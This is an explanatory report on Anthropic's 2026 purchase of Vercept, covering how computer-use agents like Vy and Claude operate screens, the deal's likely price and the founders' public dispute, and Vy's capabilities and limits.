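# Anthropic's acquisition of Vercept, maker of the Vy computer-use agent

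## The purchase in brief and how an AI agent operates a computer

On 25 February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced that it had bought Vercept, a Seattle startup. Vercept's product, Vy, operated a person's computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Three of Vercept's co-founders, Kiana Ehsani, Luca Weihs and Ross Girshick, joined Anthropic to work on Claude's ability to do the same. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that Vercept had a staff of 20 and that an unspecified number of colleagues joined Anthropic with the co-founders. Vercept gave Vy's users 30 days' notice that the program would close and suggested Claude as a replacement. The companies did not disclose the price.

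Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings and former OpenAI executives, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its Claude models are large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text. They can also interpret images, write code and, since October 2024, control a desktop. Researchers from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, started Vercept, a far smaller company, in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic acquires AI startup Vercept to enhance Claude's computer use features* (2026) reports that a worker could ask Vercept's agent, Vy, to summarize documents stored on the computer and add material from the web.

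The Vercept purchase looks like an acqui-hire, a deal in which one company buys another mainly to employ its staff, because Vy was shut down and Anthropic's announcement focused on the team's expertise. Formally, it was a sale of the company, as Vercept's law firm, Mintz, describes it, and GeekWire reported that Anthropic got Vercept's technology as well as its people. Vy's closing doesn't show whether Anthropic mainly wanted the staff or the technology. Anthropic had launched its own desktop program, Claude Cowork, a month earlier, and a buyer that wanted only the technology might also have shut down a product that overlapped with its own.

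### The agent loop

AI companies use the term "computer use" to mean an AI model operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. A computer-use agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The program captures the screen, the model interprets the image and chooses an action, and the program carries out that action. The loop repeats until the task is done.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's documentation for developers, explains that Claude operates a computer through a second program, which the developer writes or adapts. This program sends Claude the user's request and a list of 17 possible actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and waiting. Claude replies with one or more of these actions. A click usually comes with pixel coordinates, measured from the top left corner of the screenshot. The program performs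 the actions in order and returns the results, and Claude then chooses what to do next. The loop ends when Claude answers in plain text without requesting another action, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds, which the developer sets to limit costs.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, write the same cycle as two equations, which in simpler notation come to this:

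$$A_n \sim M(T, H_n) \quad \text{and} \quad (X_{n+1}, P_{n+1}) = F(X_n, A_n)$$

Here $T$ is the task, $P_n$ is the picture on the screen at step $n$, and $H_n$ is the history of everything the agent has seen and done so far. The model $M$ uses these to pick an action $A_n$. The software $F$ then moves from its current state $X_n$ to a new one and displays a new picture. The $\sim$ means that the model samples its action from a range of likely ones, so the same task can go differently on two runs. The model receives only the picture $P$, never the state $X$, so it cannot see a dialog hidden behind another window or a notification that appears and vanishes between two screenshots. Anthropic acknowledged the second limitation in 2024, when it compared Claude's view of the screen to a flipbook.

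Suppose a user has an invoice open on the left of the screen and a spreadsheet on the right, and asks the agent to enter the invoice total in the row for April. Claude first requests a screenshot. The display is 2560 by 1440 pixels, but the model accepts images only up to a certain size, so the second program shrinks the screenshot to 1280 by 720 before sending it. The figures on the invoice are hard to read at that size, so Claude requests a zoom on the lower part of the invoice and receives it at full resolution. The total is 1,482.50, with a subtotal just above it.

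Claude now sends a batch of four actions: click at (900, 412), type 1482.50, press Return, take a screenshot. The second program doubles the coordinates to fit the real display, clicks at (1800, 824), and performs the other three actions. If one of the actions had failed outright, the program would have skipped the remainder and reported which one failed, and Claude would have planned again from that point.

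But suppose the click lands one row too high, and the total goes into the row for March. The program still reports success, because it did click and type. The error shows only in the new screenshot, and the model will catch it only if it compares the screenshot with the task. It can then undo the entry, enter the number in the right row and check again. Otherwise, it tells the user that the job is finished and leaves a wrong figure in the accounts. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. It recommends instructing Claude to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the outcome before moving on. It also cautions that complex spreadsheet operations may take several attempts.

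### Why work through the screen at all

An agent can often control software more directly through an API, or application programming interface, which lets one program send commands to another without using its screen. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of scheduling a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar. An agent using the calendar's API can create the meeting with a single call, while one working through the screen has to open the page, find the day, fill in the fields and press the button, and each step takes time and can go wrong.

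Operating software through the screen can cost much more than using an API. In Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, the same job in an administration panel took 53 steps and 551,000 tokens (the units of text and image data AI companies charge for) through the screen, compared with 8 calls and 12,000 tokens through an API. Reflex is a vendor with an interest in the API route and it chose the job, so the factor of 45 is only one data point, but the API's lower cost isn't in dispute.

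The argument for having agents use the screen is that APIs don't cover everything people can do in a program. In *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage*, Peng (2026) checked which of 1,299 functions that 30 well-known programs offer to human users an agent could also call through an official interface. It could call 71.5% of them fully, 16.5% only in part and 12.0% not at all. Coverage was highest for developer platforms such as GitHub, while the video editor CapCut exposed almost nothing. Peng also gave an agent 19 tasks on functions that had no official interface, without access to the screen, and it completed none of them, as one would expect. It completed 56 of 58 tasks on functions with a full interface and good documentation.

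These figures probably understate the gap for office work at large, because Peng included only mature products with public developer documentation. That would exclude, for example, an insurer's twenty-year-old claims system. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that many important applications have incomplete or inaccessible APIs, and recommends that agents use structured calls where these are adequate and the screen where they are not. Anthropic's documentation similarly says that Claude typically uses the computer tool alongside a command line and a text editor, and suggests a separate browser tool that reads the page itself for work that stays inside web pages.

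Agents lose less accuracy by working through the screen than they used to, and the penalty now seems to lie more in time and money. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents confined to the screen with agents confined to typed commands on 440 desktop tasks across 18 applications. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command agent 48.2%, but the command agent rose to 69.3% when the researchers added missing commands. Aggarwal and Welleck compared screen and API control in four programs of their own, using the same model for both. The scores were within four points of each other, with the screen ahead in two of the four programs. Those programs displayed three-dimensional scenes and videos, a different kind of work from bookkeeping, but Aggarwal and Welleck also cite outside work in which the strongest agents do about as well by either route.

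Office software that operates other software through its screens, usually called robotic process automation (RPA), is much older than Claude. A person records or writes out a fixed procedure (open this window, copy that field, paste it there) and the tool repeats it. *UFO2* (2025), a paper on a desktop agent system, explains that reordered buttons or a renamed menu can break such a script silently, so someone has to keep repairing it. Newer tools are a little less fragile. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) explains that RPA moved on from recorded mouse positions to identifying the elements of an interface, such as a particular button or field. A script of that kind can keep working when a button is moved, but it can't work out what to do when the procedure itself changes. An agent built on a language model gets a goal instead of a procedure,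 and according to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, current ones can interpret unfamiliar interfaces.

A fixed script is still hard to beat where nothing changes. For *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues built a script and an AI agent to fetch breast-imaging reports from a laboratory's web portal in Brazil. They ran each one twice, a week apart, on the same 69 patients.

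| | Fixed script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Time per patient | 16.07 seconds | 207.21 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small, cheap model that was well behind the leading ones by the time the study appeared, so the accuracy gap is weak evidence of how a strong agent would perform. More importantly, the interface was stable, so the experiment measured what is lost by using a flexible agent where flexibility isn't needed. It didn't test how either program would handle a redesign. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2025 that agents, too, can fail when a layout changes in an unfamiliar way.

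The value of the Vercept purchase depends partly on how much work an agent needs to do through the screen. That ability matters most for software that APIs reach badly or not at all, and for work too irregular to justify a script. There is a lot of such work, but each new API reduces the amount.

### Finding, planning and repairing

The invoice example called on three abilities, and an agent can be good at one and poor at another.

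Interface grounding is the ability to turn a description such as "the Save button" into the right position on the screen. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, its October 2024 account of the first version, says that training Claude to count pixels accurately was critical because the model otherwise had trouble giving mouse commands. Small targets remain difficult. In an example from Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a high-resolution display shrinks to about 5 pixels in the image the model receives.

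Grounding was also Vercept's specialty. Vy relied on VyUI, the startup's own model for understanding screens. The Decoder guessed in *Anthropic acquires Vercept to give Claude sharper eyes* that this model had attracted Anthropic. Agents of two years ago needed a separate grounding model or numbered labels laid over the screenshot, as Aggarwal and Welleck recount, but general models have since learned to write click coordinates as ordinary text and need neither. If that is right, the finished VyUI model had little to add to Claude by 2026, though knowing how to train such a model could still have been very valuable.

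Planning is the ability to put many steps in a sensible order and keep track of the goal. For example, an agent must read the total before leaving the invoice, then find the right sheet and the right row. The third ability is noticing when something has gone wrong and fixing it. Anthropic's advice to developers gives some evidence that these two abilities are separate from grounding. In its internal tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus reasoned better. Extra thinking time helped most with planning a sequence, recovering from an unexpected screen, checking the screen against the instructions and handling difficult projects in professional software, but it added little for ordinary clicks.

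Repairing errors can greatly increase how often an agent finishes a long task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the agent succeeds in $0.98^{50}$ of its attempts, or about 36%. If it catches and fixes half of its errors, each step comes out right 99% of the time and the success rate rises to about 61%, even though its clicking is no more accurate. Real errors aren't independent, and some can't be undone (a sent email, for instance), so these figures are only rough. Still, they are a reason not to treat clicking accuracy as a measure of how often an agent completes its tasks.

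### The question and the evidence

Claude has become better at operating computers since February 2026, but it was already improving quickly before then, and Anthropic changes many things between models. Nobody can test a Claude built without the Vercept team, so whether buying Vercept helped has to be inferred from several kinds of indirect evidence.

Company records and participants' statements can establish what each side received and what reasons people gave for the deal, though most of those people had a stake in how it looked. Vercept's published record on Vy and VyUI shows what the team had built and could have brought to Anthropic. Controlled tests of Claude from before and after the sale can show when any improvement occurred, and tests of separate abilities can show whether it was in grounding, where Vercept was strongest, or elsewhere. Reports from everyday use can show whether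 gains in tests carry over to people's work. Similar acquisitions, along with studies of what happens to acquired teams, give a rough idea of how often such deals succeed.

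## What records and participants say about the sale

### The founders and their backers

Vercept was founded in 2024 and was independent for little more than a year. Mintz described it as less than 15 months old at the sale, so it must have been founded in the last few weeks of 2024.

Four of them worked there full-time. Kiana Ehsani, the chief executive, has a doctorate in computer vision and spent nearly a decade at the Allen Institute for AI, where she led work on robotics and embodied AI, which trains agents to see and act in physical or simulated surroundings. Luca Weihs managed research at the institute and worked on AI agents and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Ross Girshick, who had also worked at Meta, was a pioneer in applying deep learning to computer vision. Matt Deitke led some of the institute's best-known projects, including Molmo,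 a family of open models that interpret images and can point to things in them, and Objaverse, a large collection of 3D objects.

GeekWire counts a fifth co-founder, Oren Etzioni, who was the institute's first chief executive and stepped down in 2022. *Vercept Joins Anthropic*, a statement by Madrona, a venture capital firm that had invested in Vercept, lists only the other four as full-time founders and thanks Etzioni for his support. Etzioni, who did not run the company day to day, later criticized the sale publicly.

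The founders' research on embodied agents was related to computer use. An embodied agent looks at a room through a camera, decides what to do, acts and looks again. A computer-use agent repeats the same steps with a screen instead of a room. The title of a paper by Aggarwal and Welleck makes the same comparison.

In January 2025, weeks after its founding, Vercept raised $16 million in a seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares. According to PitchBook, a database of private companies, the round gave Vercept a post-money valuation of $67 million, which includes the $16 million raised. The investors therefore got about 24% of Vercept and valued it at $51 million before their investment. The company didn't reveal Vy until after the round, so most of that $51 million must have been a bet on the founders.

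Reports differ on who led the round, but GeekWire's version is almost certainly right. It named Fifty Years, a San Francisco venture firm, in both 2025 and 2026, and said that Point Nine Capital and the AI2 Incubator also took part. PoweredByAI's *Anthropic acquires computer-use AI startup Vercept* (2026), a repost of TechCrunch's report, names Seth Bannon of "A12" as the lead investor. Bannon founded Fifty Years, so this report seems to have attached him to the wrong firm. "A12" is a misreading of AI2, the incubator that grew out of the Allen Institute and was Vercept's first institutional backer.

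Well-known individuals also invested in the round, including Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind. Their investments are some evidence of the founders' standing in the field, but weaker evidence of Vercept's prospects, since wealthy individuals often put small sums into many startups.

GeekWire reported that Vercept had eight full-time employees in 2025 and 20 employees in February 2026. The company probably grew, though the second number comes from LinkedIn, where interns and contractors can also list themselves. The first number is easier to check because GeekWire's 2025 article included a team photograph of eight people: the four full-time founders, a founding researcher, a founding engineer and two members of technical staff.

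Vercept raised more money after the seed round. When Ehsani announced the sale, she put the total at more than $50 million, which leaves roughly $34 million beyond the seed round. The date and terms of the later funding aren't public. Madrona may have invested then, since GeekWire doesn't name it among the seed investors.

In mid-2025 Vercept lost Deitke to Meta, which had reportedly offered him $250 million over four years to join its Superintelligence Lab. That was nearly four times Vercept's January valuation and about five times the total it ever raised. Pay packages of this size usually depend on staying for the full term, so Deitke may receive less than the reported figure. Even so, Vercept had only a few tens of millions in the bank and could not have matched the offer.

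There is little evidence that Deitke's departure started a decline at Vercept. The company had more staff at the time of the sale than GeekWire reported in 2025, and Deitke publicly congratulated his former colleagues on joining Anthropic. But because he had left, the acquisition did not include the researcher who had led Molmo, which can point to things in an image, a task very close to interface grounding.

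### What Anthropic may have paid

When GeekWire asked about the undisclosed price, Vercept referred the question to Anthropic. Anthropic has since published its accounts because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before such a sale, is dated 26 October. An amendment of 2 November extended the accounts to the end of September, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November.

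The price Anthropic paid for Vercept remains unconfirmed. If Anthropic disclosed it, the figure would be in the notes to those accounts. But US accounting rules let a company group together purchases that are too small to matter individually, so Anthropic did not have to list Vercept separately.

The purchase was almost certainly small by Anthropic's standards. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, including $11.6 billion in the second quarter. That leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter, when Anthropic bought Vercept, so a price of $100 million would have been about two days' revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by the time of the filing. A company with that much money can buy a team on a fairly modest chance that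 it will help, so the purchase alone is weak evidence that Anthropic expected a large improvement in Claude.

The best clue to the form of payment comes from Madrona, which wrote that it became a small investor in Anthropic "in conjunction with this transaction". This suggests that Anthropic paid at least part of the price in its own shares. When OpenAI bought Statsig, another company in Madrona's portfolio, Madrona chose to take its proceeds entirely in OpenAI stock. It didn't say "entirely" about Vercept, so it may have received a mix of cash and shares, but the absence of one word is weak evidence. Other Vercept shareholders may have had different terms.

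Etzioni told GeekWire that he had received a positive return, which is the best clue to the sale price. The price this implies depends on how much he owned and how much the later funding had diluted his stake.

Suppose an investor bought a fraction $s$ of the company in the seed round, and Vercept then issued new shares to later investors until they owned 20% of it. The seed investor's fraction shrinks to $0.8s$. If the sale price is $P$, in millions of dollars, and everyone is paid in proportion to their shares, the investor breaks even when

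$$0.8 \times s \times P = s \times 67, \quad \text{so} \quad P = \frac{67}{0.8} \approx 84.$$

So a seed investor would break even at a sale price of about $84 million. The 20% is an assumption, but the answer doesn't depend on it much. The table below assumes the later investors put in $34 million.

| Share owned by later investors | Post-money valuation this implies | Sale price at which seed investors break even |
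|---|---|---|
| 10% | $340 million | $74 million |
| 20% | $170 million | $84 million |
| 30% | $113 million | $96 million |

If the later investors had paid the same price per share as the seed investors, they would have owned about 34% of the company, and the break-even price would have been $101 million. The break-even price could be higher only if Vercept's valuation fell between the two rounds or the company issued many shares in other ways, such as to staff.

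This calculation ignores preference rights, which venture investors usually have. The most common kind lets them choose, in a sale, between taking back the money they put in and taking their proportional share of the proceeds. Vercept's terms aren't public. If all its investors had this right and ranked equally, the seed investors would have broken even at any price from $50 million to about $101 million, and made a profit only above that. Below $101 million, the later investors would do better by taking back their $34 million, which would leave less than $67 million for everyone else, and the seed investors' share of that would be less than they had invested.

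Etzioni's "positive return" therefore suggests a price above roughly $100 million if he invested on ordinary seed terms. But he was also a co-founder, and founders usually get their shares for almost nothing. He could have made a profit on those shares at any price above $50 million, since investors would have their money back and something would be left for everyone else. A price above $50 million seems likely and one above $100 million quite plausible, but his remark doesn't indicate an upper limit.

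The hosts of GeekWire's podcast speculated that Deitke's move to Meta may have been worth more than the sale of the whole company. The two amounts aren't really comparable, because Meta offered pay for four years of future work, whereas a purchase price goes to shareholders for what they already own. In an acqui-hire, the buyer often pays both the shareholders and, through salary and stock, the employees who stay. Nobody has disclosed how Anthropic divided its spending on Vercept. An investor who wasn't joining Anthropic, such as Etzioni, would have received only the shareholder payment, so investors and departing founders have different reasons to like a deal.

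Any Anthropic shares that Vercept's owners received have since risen a great deal in value. On 12 February 2026, 13 days before the purchase, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, as Penchan (2026) recounts. The next round, in May, valued the company at $965 billion after $65 billion of new money, according to Anthropic (2026). The new money has to come off before comparing the two, because it paid for new shares and didn't make the old ones more valuable. The value of a share therefore rose by a factor of about

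$$\frac{965 - 65}{380} \approx 2.4.$$

This assumes that the $380 billion included the money raised in February, that Vercept's owners received their shares at that round's price, and that Anthropic issued no other shares in between. It probably did issue some, for instance to employees, which would make the true factor a little lower.

To combine the two calculations, suppose for illustration that an investor put $1 million into the seed round, that later funding diluted the stake by 20%, and that Anthropic paid $150 million, half of it in shares. The investor would have received about $1.8 million in cash and shares in February, which would have been worth about $3.0 million by May.

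Anthropic's shares rose again when it went public in November. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) cites an Axios estimate that the offering price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it had promised but not yet issued. Once the roughly $94 billion of shares sold in the offering is subtracted, that valuation implies that a share received in the February sale and kept would have been worth about three and a half times its original value. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives the first day's closing price as just over $97, which would raise the multiple to about four. These multiples are rougher than the one for May because the valuations may not count shares in the same way.

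### Why Vercept sold

Anthropic said in its announcement that Vercept's staff had spent years working out how AI systems can see and act inside ordinary software, and that this expertise applied directly to some of Anthropic's hardest problems. It expected the deal to help Claude with tasks that take many steps in live applications, such as navigating a spreadsheet or managing work across several tools. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also singled out perception and interaction as problems Vercept was solving. GeekWire's account of the announcement doesn't mention Vy's customers or revenue as reasons for the deal, which fits with Anthropic's decision to close the product.

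Mintz, which advised Vercept, says Anthropic sought Vercept out. Mintz was advertising its own work, but Ehsani's account is similar. She wrote on LinkedIn that Vercept had a "comfortable runway and a successful product" when the opportunity came up. (Runway is how long a startup can operate before its money runs out.) She said the two companies were working toward the same vision, and Vercept could either build its own version separately or get there faster with Anthropic. She called the decision easy and said the mission, not money, had driven it.

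Etzioni, by contrast, wrote on LinkedIn that Vercept was "throwing in the towel" and called the outcome sad, though he praised the team and wished it well. He told GeekWire that he was disappointed to see the company give up after little more than a year despite so much traction, and unhappy with parts of the sale process. He also said that Bannon, who sat on Vercept's board, was partly responsible for the company's failure to hire the right business people.

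Bannon replied that Etzioni had disparaged the founders' "heroic work" in achieving an outcome that most could only dream of. He also posted a version of Theodore Roosevelt's "Man in the Arena" passage, which honors people who attempt things over their critics. PoweredByAI reports that each man then accused the other of lying and making legal threats. The public record isn't enough to settle those accusations.

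Ehsani's claim about the runway is believable. If 20 employees each cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, and computing cost the same as all the staff combined, Vercept would have been spending $20 million a year. After a year of spending at that rate, it would still have had at least $30 million in February 2026, enough for another 18 months. Real spending could have been much higher, since training AI models is expensive, but there is no sign that Vercept was about to run out of money.

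Having money for another year or two did not mean Vercept could compete, however. Anthropic raised $30 billion that February, about 600 times what Vercept had raised in its lifetime, and Anthropic was only one of its rivals. GeekWire's 2025 article already listed OpenAI's Operator, Google's Project Mariner and Amazon's Nova Act, which all automated tasks in browsers or other software. By early 2026 Microsoft was adding screen automation to its Copilot assistant on Windows.

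Anthropic competed with Vercept directly and also supplied other rivals. Its Claude Cowork could work with files on the user's machine, browse the web and run plugins. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic released more than half a dozen plugins in late January for fields such as sales and project management, and that companies selling software for those fields lost billions of dollars in market value within days. On the day of the Vercept announcement, Perplexity AI introduced Perplexity Computer, an agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 for some features.

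Vy also faced free competition from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. OpenClaw had spread very quickly, and OpenAI hired its creator, Peter Steinberger, the week before the Vercept deal. SiliconANGLE suggests that Anthropic may have bought Vercept partly in response to OpenClaw's success. That is possible, but Steinberger's hiring is unlikely to have prompted the purchase, because buying a company with outside investors normally takes longer than a week.

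Vercept would have had to persuade people to pay for Vy when a free agent was available and the largest AI companies were building similar features into products their customers already used. Its main technical advantage was its model for understanding screens, and general models were becoming able to do the same job. That is a good reason for a well-funded company to sell early, since a team is worth less to a buyer that has already solved the problem without it. Ehsani didn't give this reason in public, and a chief executive about to join Anthropic would be unlikely to, but it is compatible with the reason she did give.

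It also weakens Etzioni's complaint somewhat. "Throwing in the towel" fairly describes a company that closes its product with money in the bank, but whether that was a mistake depends on how Vercept would have done on its own. Etzioni has more experience building startups than most people, and he criticized a deal that had made him money, so he wasn't simply promoting his own investment. Still, neither he nor Ehsani nor Bannon could know how an independent Vercept would have fared against these rivals.

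Some evidence supports what Etzioni said about business hiring. None of the eight people in GeekWire's 2025 photograph had a job title in sales or marketing, and the four founders among them all came from research. That is normal for a company a few months old, and Vercept may have hired commercial staff later, when it grew to about 20 people. Blaming Bannon is harder to justify on this evidence, because although a board member can press a company to hire salespeople, the chief executive usually finds and chooses them.

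Etzioni and Bannon may have quarreled largely because they were comparing the sale with different things. Most startups fail, and their investors often lose everything, so a profitable sale after 14 months is a good result by that standard. But investors who back very young companies need a few enormous successes to make up for the failures. With 20% dilution, even a $250 million sale would have returned only about three times the seed investors' money, before any gain on Anthropic's shares. Someone who thought Vercept could become a major company might well have been disappointed with that return.

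Nearly everyone who has spoken about the sale had something to gain or protect. Ehsani was about to start work at Anthropic. Bannon had led the seed round and benefits from being known as an investor who stands by founders. Madrona had a successful investment to announce, and Etzioni had fallen out with people involved in the deal. Their statements are most reliable on facts they knew first-hand, such as how much Vercept had raised or whether an investor made a profit, and much less reliable on motives.

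Ehsani and Etzioni agree that Vy was doing well, though they drew opposite conclusions about the sale. Their agreement counts for less because both were co-founders and had the same reason to think well of the product. Neither has given figures to support the claim. Ehsani told GeekWire in 2025 that the response to Vy had exceeded expectations, but she didn't share revenue or user growth numbers.

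## What Vercept's own product record shows about Vy

### From a Mac app to a Windows version

Vercept released Vy for the Mac in spring 2025, in April according to the AI product directory Future Tools (2025). Deitke, who later left for Meta, signed the launch note, which hunted.space's *Vy by Vercept* reproduces. He wrote that Vy would use a person's own accounts and programs, with no plugins or extra logins. According to the software review site G2, the app could also run jobs at set times or in the background while the user did something else.

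Later that year Vercept rebuilt the program. A GeekWire profile of Ehsani, published shortly before 11 December, reported that a new version for Windows and macOS had come out that week. Ehsani said it was more robust and did much better on benchmarks, but gave no numbers. Vercept had 12 people at the time. *Transcending the Limits of Human-Machine Interactions* (2025), an account of a talk with Ehsani from SCB 10X, the investment arm of a Thai banking group, calls the Windows version a beta and says users' saved workflows would sync between their devices.

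Around January 2026, Vercept announced Vy again on Product Hunt, a site where makers present new products and visitors vote on them. Ehsani's note there opens by greeting "HN", short for Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. She probably wrote it for readers who would look for flaws, and it is much more candid than Vercept's other publicity.

### Where Vy ran

News reports of the sale differ on whose computer Vy operated. TechCrunch's report, relayed in OODAloop's *Anthropic acquires computer-use AI startup Vercept*, describes Vy as a cloud-based agent that could operate a remote MacBook. A trade article from the next day, *Anthropic buys Vercept, deepening push into AI task automation* (2026), describes it similarly, but The Decoder wrote that Vercept's AI worked directly on the user's machine.

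The Decoder was right about the app that Vercept offered for download. In *Installing Mac App*, Vercept asks new users to grant Vy two permissions, Accessibility and Screen Recording. On a Mac, the first lets a program control other programs and the second lets it capture the screen. An agent that only operated a remote MacBook would not need either permission on the user's own computer. The trade article adds little to TechCrunch's account because its description is so similar that it may have been based on TechCrunch's.

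But Vy depended on the cloud for its decisions. Briefly's *I let AI control my entire PC. Here's what happened* excerpts a hands-on review from the business magazine Fast Company, whose reviewer found that Vy uploaded a screenshot to Vercept's servers for every action. Those servers analyzed the screenshots, while Vy clicked and typed on the user's computer.

That may be all TechCrunch meant by "cloud". Its description of a remote MacBook could also have come from Vercept's plans. SCB 10X reports that Ehsani wanted people to be able to send a command from a phone and have a laptop at home carry it out. Vercept may have had something like this running by February 2026, perhaps even on its own Macs, but its launch notes and users' accounts describe a program that runs on the user's own computer.

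SCB 10X wrote that sensitive data never left the machine, and G2's product description includes a similar claim. Given the uploads, neither claim can be true of the version Fast Company tried. When Vercept launched the Mac app, it credited Vy's abilities partly to "frontier reasoning agents". The privacy claims fit poorly with that description too, since the leading models of 2025 mostly ran in their makers' data centers.

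Vercept could have accurately made the narrower claim that users didn't have to give it a password or connect an account, because Vy worked in programs where they had already logged in. But if a payroll spreadsheet was open on the screen, the salaries went to Vercept's servers with the screenshot. One Product Hunt reviewer, who had used Vy for more than six months, praised it as the most privacy-friendly agent they had tried, but may not have known that it sent screenshots to Vercept.

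### Vercept's model and other companies' models

According to Vercept's description of the Mac app, Vy combined the company's own screen model, VyUI, with frontier reasoning agents, the most capable general models then available. Based on this and Fast Company's description, a single step probably went as follows. The app captured the screen and uploaded the image. A reasoning model compared the image with the user's request and chose the next action, such as clicking the Save button. VyUI found the button and returned its position. The app then moved the pointer there, clicked, and captured the screen again.

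If so, VyUI handled the grounding, while outside models did most of the planning and most of the error detection. When Vy completed a long task, some of the credit belonged to whichever company had trained the reasoning model. Vy's successes are therefore better evidence that the Vercept team could improve Claude's clicking than that it could improve Claude's planning.

Vercept didn't name the supplier of the reasoning models in its launch notes. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were the obvious candidates in spring 2025, and Vercept compared VyUI with models from all three in its first launch note. All three were also developing their own computer-use agents. Anthropic may have been both a supplier to Vercept and a competitor before acquiring it, but there is no confirmation that it was a supplier.

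Renting reasoning models from suppliers spared Vercept, a company with eight employees, the expense of training a large general model, and Vy could improve whenever a supplier released a better one. But Vercept's rivals got the same improvements, often earlier, and a supplier could raise its prices or withdraw a model that Vy relied on.

The cost could also be high. The screen agent in Reflex's comparison used 551,000 tokens on one office job. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, that job would cost about $1.65, and a user who ran ten like it every working day would cost about $360 a month. Vy was a different agent, and its costs may have been several times lower or higher. Vercept had to cover them for anyone who used Vy for free, at prices that included the supplier's profit, while a supplier running its own agent pays only for the computing.

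This arrangement may have changed by the end of 2025. Ehsani told GeekWire in December that Vercept was training models more efficiently than anyone else. She may have meant that Vercept had begun replacing the outside models, or only that it was training VyUI more efficiently.

### Teaching Vy a job

Users could describe a job to Vy in ordinary words. They could also do the job once while Vy recorded them, then have Vy repeat it on command. SCB 10X calls this method "watch-and-repeat". If Vy couldn't handle an exception, the user could show it the missing steps. By January 2026 users could also save one of Vy's successful runs as a reusable workflow, without demonstrating the job first.

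A single demonstration doesn't show which details of a task should change the next time. Suppose a bookkeeper records herself entering an invoice total in the row for April. A simple recorded script would put every later invoice in that row too. Vy had to work out that the row depends on the invoice's date while the spreadsheet stays the same. The bookkeeper could name the month in her command or correct Vy the first time it chose the wrong row. Vercept advertised that showing Vy a task once was enough, but it gave no figures for how often a workflow taught that way worked on the next invoice.

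While Vy worked, the user could watch each step, pause the agent or take back the mouse. That is a sensible safeguard on a program with access to someone's email and files, but watching takes up the time the agent was supposed to save, especially if the agent is slow.

### A banner in Canva

Arun Chintam, a Product Hunt user, described asking Vy to make a LinkedIn banner, the wide image at the top of a profile page, in Canva, an online design program. He said Vy went to Canva and started the banner without trouble, but struggled to select and replace text. It often tried to change the name and then moved to the next task too soon, leaving the text blank or incomplete. It also took a long time to interpret each screen.

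Vy seems to have made two mistakes. It failed to replace the text, perhaps because it clicked in slightly the wrong place or typed before the text box was ready. It then carried on even though the box was empty. A better screen model might have prevented the first mistake. More accurate clicking wouldn't have prevented the second, which was a failure to check the result, as with the invoice total entered in the wrong row.

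Chintam still saw "immense potential" in Vy. His review is undated, so he may have used the first version of Vy, and the rebuilt version may have handled Canva better.

### The tasks Ehsani recommended

In her January note, Ehsani described herself as skeptical of many agent demonstrations and set out where Vy worked. She recommended it for "bounded tasks", which a person could explain in a paragraph and finish in a few minutes, and particularly for clicking, typing, scrolling and copying among a few familiar programs. She advised against using it for very long unsupervised runs, creative work that needed pixel precision, and some unusual interfaces that change a lot as people use them. She wrote that Vercept was still improving Vy's reliability and learning which jobs people should hand over to it.

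This is a much smaller ambition than making the mouse and keyboard "a thing of the past", which SCB 10X had reported as the goal a few weeks earlier. The two are compatible, since the larger one was a distant goal, but a buyer of Vy in January 2026 would have got the modest product. Ehsani's list is better evidence of what Vy could do than the larger goal is, because she had a commercial reason to make the list longer.

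Vy was also slow. Fast Company's reviewer had mixed results and estimated that a routine taking a person ten seconds might take Vy five minutes, or 30 times as long. The reviewer probably used the rebuilt version, since they described Vy as an app for both Windows and Mac.

Slowness is less of a problem if the user can walk away. Suppose a job takes $h$ minutes by hand, and that giving it to Vy costs $a$ minutes of the user's attention for explaining the job and checking the result. Vy succeeds with probability $p$, and when it fails, the user does the job by hand after all. On average, Vy saves time if

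$$a + (1-p)\,h < h, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > \frac{a}{h}.$$

For a five-minute job that needs one minute of the user's attention, Vy would only have to succeed on more than 20% of attempts to save the user time. It could never save time on a ten-second job that takes longer to explain than to do, unless the user has saved a workflow and runs it repeatedly. A user who watches Vy from start to finish is occupied for the whole run, so a slow agent saves no time, however reliable it is.

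Very long jobs, however, are more likely to fail because each additional step can go wrong. Ehsani's advice makes sense because a job of a few minutes is long enough to be worth delegating and short enough for Vy to have a fair chance of finishing.

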